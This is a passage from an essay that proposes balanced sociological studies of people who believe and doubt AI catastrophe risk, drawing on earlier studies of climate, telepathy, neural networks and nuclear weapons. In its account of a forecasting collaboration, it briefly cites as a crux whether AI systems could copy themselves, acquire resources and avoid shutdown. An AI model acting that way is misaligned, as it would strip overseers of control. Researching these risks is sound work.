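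The other likely cause is that researchers think doubters are wrong. Those who treat the consensus as settled want to know why somebody would reject it. Again, this is probably only part of the answer, because people who depart from the consensus in the opposite direction, and expect climate change to wipe out humanity within decades, seem to have attracted less research. That may be because they have had less success in blocking laws. Scholars have been most interested in people they consider both influential and mistaken.

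If attention should follow power, the climate example supports studying AI companies, their investors and the political groups they fund, along with the foundations and executives who warn of catastrophe. Scholars can do that now, whatever they think of the risk, and change whom they study as influence shifts.

If scholars should pay more attention to the side that is wrong, they would first need something like the agreement that exists on climate. In 2004 Oreskes reported that none of the 928 abstracts she had examined from scientific papers on climate change rejected the consensus. Opinion on AI is much less uniform, as the answers to Field's survey showed. Climate scientists could also test their theories against more than a century of temperature records, while much of the dispute over AI concerns systems that nobody has built.

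The climate example doesn't even show which side of the AI dispute resembles the doubters. Skeptics resemble them in offering reassurance, and some have money at stake in an industry that regulation would restrict. Yampolskiy relied on this likeness when he borrowed the term "denial". Believers also resemble them, because many academics regard them as a small movement with rich backers and an unusual view of the evidence. Which comparison a scholar starts from will determine whether they study a skeptic like Huang or a believer like Soares.

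Lahsen's article suggests that researchers can study both sides before they know who is right about AI risk. Her explanation depends on what the three physicists had done in their careers, what they valued and what they feared losing. It would apply equally well if the climate were not warming. An anthropologist could ask a senior machine learning researcher about the same things, whether that researcher thinks extinction is science fiction or has started to fear it.

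## Studies that would correct the imbalance

Lahsen's work on climate science is one of a few studies that look for the causes of belief on both sides of a dispute. Others cover telepathy, neural networks and nuclear weapons. These studies offer some guidance on how to reach opposing groups and on what researchers can learn from the group that others have neglected.

### Telepathy, perceptrons and the bomb

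The sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch studied parapsychologists and the scientists who rejected their claims. In *The construction of the paranormal* (Collins and Pinch, 1979), they distinguished a "constitutive forum" of experiments and journal articles from a "contingent forum" of gossip, popular journalism, and decisions about money and jobs. Scientists usually say that only experiments and articles should settle a question, but much of the opposition to parapsychology appeared in the contingent forum. In *Is anti-science not-science?* (Pinch and Collins, 1979), they refused to treat any set of ideas as anti-scientific in itself and instead asked why critics gave parapsychology that label.

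The critics made much of their case in public, where anyone could follow it. Many AI risk skeptics do the same. LeCun's remark about paranoia and Jordan's about Parisian cafés both come from interviews, so a researcher who read only journal articles would miss them.

In *Science in the New Age* (1993), the anthropologist David Hess compared parapsychologists, organised skeptics and New Age practitioners such as crystal healers, and set aside the question of who was right. According to a 2019 review with the same title, he found that each group saw itself as heroically defending society against the others. The parapsychologist J. B. Rhine fought materialism, and the skeptics fought the irrational world of the occult. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn praised the book, and enjoyed reading how parapsychologists claimed to be more scientific than New Agers while skeptics claimed to be more scientific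 than parapsychologists. A study of parapsychologists alone could easily have presented these habits as peculiar to a fringe science.

Hess needed more help to learn about parapsychologists' private experiences. For *Disciplining Heterodoxy, Circumventing Discipline* (Hess, 1992), he wrote to thirteen academics about how their research had affected their careers, and six answered in detail. He then talked with twenty researchers at a conference in 1990, thirteen of whom reported some prejudice, and recorded longer interviews with eight. He thought people opened up partly because he had done nearly ten years of fieldwork with parapsychologists. His evidence comes from the people who felt the pressure, and he did not try to measure how effective that pressure was. Believers in university departments and skeptics in AI safety circles may have similar stories, and a fair study would collect accounts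 from both groups.

Mikel Olazaran studied a dispute within AI about perceptrons, simple neural networks that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. According to what he calls the official history, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in the 1960s that this approach had no future, and researchers gave it up. For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, he interviewed researchers in the United States and wrote to others. *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) closely examines Minsky and Papert's proofs and arguments. Olazaran concluded that the official history grew out of the success of symbolic AI, a rival approach that builds intelligence from explicit rules. Symbolic AI had acquired its own ways of distributing money and authority. Researchers rewrote the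 history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

Well-informed people once treated a technical question about AI as closed, then reopened it twenty years later. Olazaran took from his supervisor, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, the question of why people found a technical reason compelling when they could, in principle, have challenged it. An interviewer could ask this of a skeptic who thinks people can always switch off a machine, and of a believer who thinks they can't. Olazaran also argued that technical superiority can't explain why one side wins, because the dispute determines what counts as superior. A study of AI risk doesn't need to assume this, since a proof can change someone's mind long before a dispute ends.

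Olazaran's interviewees had a stake in how he told the story. Papert admitted in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?* that he was not "a neutral observer", and complained that the standard version cast him in something like a fairy tale. Interviewers therefore need to check people's memories against dated documents.

Hugh Gusterson studied the most secretive institution, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. According to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, he was an anti-nuclear activist in San Francisco who feared dying in a nuclear war. He debated a Livermore scientist at a local high school, was impressed by him, and moved to Livermore in 1987 to study the scientists. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) reports that his fieldwork there lasted two and a half years. The scientists kept their work secret even from their families, so he could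 not simply watch them work. He calls research under such conditions "polymorphous engagement", which means meeting people in many settings and combining interviews with documents and whatever else is available.

He found that the scientists did not fear the weapons they made. Three-quarters were active Christians, and an unexpected number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. Many liked the laboratory because they could do well-funded research there without the grant applications of a university or the restrictions of a private company. An activist who had stayed in San Francisco might not have guessed any of this. But to learn whether religion helps explain the scientists' calm, someone would have to compare the share of active Christians among them with the share among other people in Livermore.

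In *Nuclear Rites*, Gusterson also examined the protesters and concluded that they and the laboratory's employees were alike in surprising ways. In a passage that the Los Alamos Study Group quotes, he argues that the laboratory reshapes its employees' identities and molds "their fears, their joys, and their excitements". This is a social explanation of why people are not afraid. Nobody has yet done comparable fieldwork at a company that dismisses AI risk.

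### What believers and skeptics learned from eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together the two sides of the AI risk dispute for an adversarial collaboration, a method in which opponents work with each other to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the results, and a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), followed in the journal Risk Analysis.

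Each side had eleven people. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. The other two skeptics and all the concerned participants were experts in relevant fields. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

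Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that left humanity with fewer than a million people or a tiny economy for at least a million years. The median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Arguments from the other side did not cause all of that fall, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public began giving AI risk after GPT-4's release.

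Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides had not engaged or did not understand each other, since both could summarise the opposing arguments well. This counts against the theory that skeptics are mostly unfamiliar with the arguments, at least for skeptics willing to study them for 80 hours.

Different expectations about the next few years explained little. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions with answers by about 2030 that would change their estimates. As an illustration of a fairly informative crux, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a concerned person who starts at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. If the event happens, the person's estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The two possibilities, weighted by their chances, average out at the original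 25%:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Expectations about the longer term mattered more. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics put a 30% chance on a cluster of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

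Skeptics and concerned participants also differed in worldview. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, while the concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. These are reasons for each view, but they don't explain why a person finds one starting point more natural than the other.

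Each group thought it would learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds, which is the most interesting result for a sociologist. People may follow friends to belong, or because a trusted friend's change of mind suggests there is new evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, but they left the question to future research.

But nearly all the skeptics were generalists and all the concerned participants were specialists, so expertise and opinion are hard to separate. The results also cannot explain Huang's confidence, because superforecasters are not industry optimists.

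### A preregistered count of the literature

The cheapest new study would replace hand counts with a public procedure. A believer and a skeptic would agree on search terms, counting rules and analysis, and register them before searching. They would collect abstracts of articles, books, dissertations and conference talks from 2015 to 2026 in anthropology, sociology, religious studies, psychology and science studies. They would apply both the narrow and the broad counting rule, because the two rules produce opposite results.

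Members of the public would score each abstract without seeing its title, date or authors, as Viganola, Eitan and colleagues did for psychology. Trained coders would also read the full works and record the kinds of causes given in each, to check for asymmetric explanation.

| What to record | Who records it | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| How much the abstract tries to explain believers' views | Public raters | 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal) |
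| How much it tries to explain skeptics' views | Public raters | 1 to 7 |
| How favourably it describes each side | Public raters | 1 (very negatively) to 7 (very positively) |
| Causes of each side's view | Trained coders | Reasons and evidence, social or psychological causes, both, none |
| Whether both sides answered the same questions | Trained coders | Yes or no |

Two coders would label each work, one who fears an AI catastrophe and one who doesn't. Cohen's kappa would correct their rate of agreement for chance. If each labeled 60% of works "social or psychological" and the rest "other", they would agree on 52% of works by chance (0.6² + 0.4²). If they actually agreed on 80%, kappa would be 0.58, or 58% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A very low kappa might mean that the coders' own opinions were affecting their labels.

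Researchers would need about 180 abstracts for such a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the 0.21 found in psychology, if the scores varied similarly. With only a dozen, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 or more. The search should therefore include conference talks, which also reveal research that never reached a journal.

A consistent difference in the kinds of causes that works give for each side's views would be evidence of a distorting gap. For example, works on believers might offer only social or psychological causes at least 20 percentage points more often than works on skeptics do. The margin of error would be about 14 points with 100 works on each side and about 25 points with 30. If the rates were similar, the study would have found at most an attention gap.

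A short experiment could then test whether the attention gap misleads readers even when every study is fair. Half of 400 readers would see ten abstracts in the proportions the search found, and the other half would see five about each side. All would then rate how much each side's view comes from evidence and how much from circumstances. If only the first group credited the less-studied side with more evidence, uneven attention would have distorted that group's judgment. If both groups gave similar answers, the warning that explanations pile up would look overstated.

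### Two workplaces and one set of field notes

Ethnographers could compare an AI safety organisation with a laboratory or investment firm whose staff mostly dismiss catastrophic risk. The two should be in the same city and employ similar numbers of people. Two ethnographers who disagree about the risk would each spend six months at one site and then swap, so that readers could tell differences between the workplaces from differences between the observers. Kaplan's fieldwork among AI developers may show which daily tasks are worth watching.

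Both would follow the same events, such as hiring decisions, lunches, and the week after a major AI incident, and log every time someone doubted the prevailing view. For each doubt, they would record whether the person spoke in a meeting or in private, who heard it, and whether colleagues responded with an argument, a joke, silence or a penalty. If colleagues answered 40 of 60 doubts with arguments at the safety organisation and 20 of 60 at the firm, the safety organisation would be the more open of the two, regardless of its reputation.

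If newcomers at both sites adopted the prevailing view mainly because of friends, managers and hopes of promotion, studies that report such pressures only among believers would have misled readers. If the pressures were strong at the safety organisation and weak at the firm, the existing emphasis on believers' social lives would be about right. Two workplaces can't show how common either pattern is, but one conformist firm that is unworried about AI risk would disprove the idea that only believers conform.

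### Career histories in matched pairs

For a broader comparison, researchers could interview 60 believers and 60 skeptics, matching each believer with a skeptic who has a similar job, degree, seniority and employer and who entered the field at about the same time. This matching would avoid the weakness in the Forecasting Research Institute's groups.

Everyone would answer the same questions in the same order. The interviewer would begin with the person's career and bring up AI risk only later, so that people have less chance to arrange their past to fit their opinion. The main questions could be:

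- When did you first hear that AI might cause a catastrophe, and what did you think?
- Which people did you discuss it with most, and what did they believe?
- Who was paying you at the time, and what would the opposite opinion have cost you?
- Which argument or experience changed your estimate most?
- What is the best argument against your view, and what would change your mind?

The interviewers would check dates against CVs and old posts. An assistant would remove statements of the interviewee's view on AI risk from each transcript before anyone coded it, though coders would still be able to infer some interviewees' views from the remaining text.

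Suppose the question is whether a close friend held the view first. In 32 of the 60 pairs, both people or neither might have had such a friend, which does nothing to separate believers from skeptics. In the other 28 pairs, the friend might appear only on the believer's side 20 times and only on the skeptic's side 8 times. If friends mattered equally to both, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. (These figures are invented.)

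Such a result would support the emphasis on believers' friendships and suggest that the gap in attention isn't distorting. If the split were closer to 14 and 14, friendship would be a cause of opinions about AI on both sides, and a literature that mentioned it only for believers would be misleading. The same test would work for funding, technical training and fear of ridicule. But if the researchers tested a dozen unrelated causes at the usual 5% threshold, and none made a difference, there would still be about a 46% chance that at least one looked significant. They should therefore name the most important causes before testing.

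### People who changed their minds

Studying people who changed their minds about AI risk between 2023 and 2026 could help show whether the belief or its supposed cause came first. The sample might include 40 people who became more worried, 40 who became less worried, and 80 who began with similar views and jobs but whose views did not change. Without the last group, a researcher couldn't tell whether the events before a change of mind were unusual.

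Studies need to measure changes in people's estimates in a way that works for both large and small estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the skeptics' median rose by only 0.02 percentage points, but this multiplied their odds of catastrophe by about 1.2. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, which reduced its odds from 1:3 to 1:4, a factor of about 1.3. A researcher could count as a change any shift that multiplies or divides a person's odds by at least four, such as from 1% to 4% or from 20% to 5%.

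Public converts are easy to find but unusual, and may be promoting books or answering old friends. Researchers would do better to start with people whose opinions were already on record, such as the institute's 22 participants or the respondents to Field's survey, and ask them to take part again. These groups may include few converts, so the researchers would probably still need public ones. Interviews and dated records would establish when each person met new arguments, made new friends or changed jobs. Interviewers should also ask whether a person had changed their mind about the technology or about society's response, since some of the institute's participants grew less worried for the second reason.

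A researcher could apply the same test to believers and skeptics by comparing what each person wrote before and after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Amodei took the attack as a warning about what more capable agents might do, while LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes.

If the same mixture of arguments, friendships and jobs preceded people becoming more worried about AI risk and people becoming less worried, the gap in scholarly attention would be more likely to have distorted the findings, because a study of new believers alone could mistake that mixture for the cause of belief. If people usually became more worried after gaining new friends and jobs, but less worried after seeing new evidence, social explanations of belief would be more justified. The opposite pattern would suggest that scholars have looked for social causes in the wrong group.

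Former insiders are also useful, though not neutral, witnesses to the places they left. The Los Alamos Study Group quotes Donald King, an administrator who quit a weapons laboratory and joined the anti-nuclear movement. He thought most of his colleagues had taken their jobs, as he had, because they needed work and the pay was good.

### Secrecy, pseudonyms and money

Companies are the hardest places for ethnographers to enter. *Institutional Obstacles to Ethnographic Observation in Engineering Industry* notes that social scientists have long valued direct observation over interviews alone, but researchers must first negotiate access. An anthropologist writing for the Society for Medical Anthropology attributes her own success with powerful scientists partly to luck, and argues that "No one should have to be this 'lucky' to study up." If a company offers only interviews, the ethnographers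 should compare them with interviews at the safety organisation and separately analyse any observations made at that organisation. Otherwise the research will again expose the private life of the more open side while relying on press statements from the other.

Some accelerationists post under pseudonyms, as Verdon did before his identity became public. An interviewer can confirm that a person controls an account by asking for a private message from it, without learning the person's name. Quoting posts word for word is riskier because readers can find the account by searching for the text. Hess protected parapsychologists by replacing their names with letters and, because the field had so few women, describing all of them as women. A pseudonym also hides a person's job and education, so anonymous accelerationists would be hard to place in matched pairs unless they disclosed both.

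Whether someone counts as a believer or a skeptic can depend on the period and outcome they are asked about. One participant whom Rosenberg and colleagues classed as a skeptic considered themselves concerned about risk, and another said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The skeptics put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, but the chance of very bad outcomes over a thousand years at 30%. Researchers should therefore record a probability, a date and a definition of catastrophe before deciding whom to call a believer.

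Lack of time, funding and participants is a more ordinary obstacle. For *Studying People to Study AI* (August 2026), Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Survey respondents rated barriers to research with human participants on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), giving lack of time 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. One interviewee had abandoned a study that would have cost $300,000, while another said a computational paper cost under $1,000. The survey was mainly about research on how AI affects people, but interviews and fieldwork with AI researchers would also need time, funding and participants.

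Supervisors can also be an obstacle. One doctoral student told Bo and colleagues that their adviser wanted only to improve benchmark scores and achieve AGI. The student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the work look like an ordinary AI doctorate. Non-profits and companies often lack formal ethics review, so an AI safety organisation or laboratory that wanted to study its own staff would do better to work with a university, which would also offer some protection to employees who criticised their managers.

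Funders often have a stake in the answer. Open Philanthropy paid for the Forecasting Research Institute's project, and its staff helped suggest the concerned participants. The institute disclosed both facts, and they don't make the results wrong, but a funder's acquaintances may resemble one another more than believers in general do. A company that sells AI would raise the same worry if it paid for a study of skeptics. Bo and colleagues suggest disclosure rules and propose non-profits as neutral intermediaries between industry and universities, but many non-profits in this field were founded to prevent an AI catastrophe, so they are not neutral on AI risk. Funding from a research council with no stake in the outcome, or joint funding from both sides, would be safer, as long as no funder could choose participants or delay publication.

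### Mixed teams and reviewers from both sides

Researchers' opinions need not disqualify them. Gusterson had been an activist, and his interest in the people he opposed led him to findings that surprised him. But readers should know what researchers believed at the start, so each member of a team could publish an estimate of the danger and a prediction of the study's findings before collecting data. Readers would then notice if researchers who believe in the risk always found that skeptics were conformists, and skeptical researchers always found the same about believers.

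In the late 1980s, a committee of the US National Research Council found no scientific justification for believing in parapsychological phenomena. *Reply to the National Research Council Study on Parapsychology*, a defence of the field, pointed out that Ray Hyman, who chaired the relevant subcommittee, had co-signed a fund-raising letter for a skeptics' organisation that asked for help in "this battle against the irrational". The committee may well have been right about telepathy, but the choice of Hyman as chairman gave parapsychologists a reason to dismiss the report without answering it.

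In its sixth issue, the journal Zetetic Scholar printed an article by the parapsychologist John Beloff about seven experiments he found convincing, followed by comments from other parapsychologists, from well-known critics such as James Randi, and from Collins. Its consulting editors in 1983 also came from both sides, and Hyman was an associate editor. The editor, Marcello Truzzi, had also wanted to admit believers to the skeptics' organisation. According to Surf Wiki, the writer Martin Gardner opposed this and felt that Truzzi "conferred too much respectability to nonsense". Some AI researchers would probably object to a panel that included Soares, and some believers would probably object to one that included Andreessen.

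Review by both believers and skeptics is still worthwhile, because each side is likely to notice when a researcher has misunderstood its arguments. People in a study could also check how it describes them. Hess sent his interviewees a draft and let them change or delete any passage they did not want quoted, and most made only minor changes. For research on AI risk, reviewers from both groups could correct facts and protect confidences but not veto conclusions, and the researchers could print any remaining objections beside the text. The Forecasting Research Institute went further and published its code and its participants' forecasts, listed by alias and camp, in a public collection called *adversarial-collab*. Ethnographers can't publish their field notes as freely, but they could publish their coding rules and let a reviewer from each side compare a sample of the notes with the published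 account.
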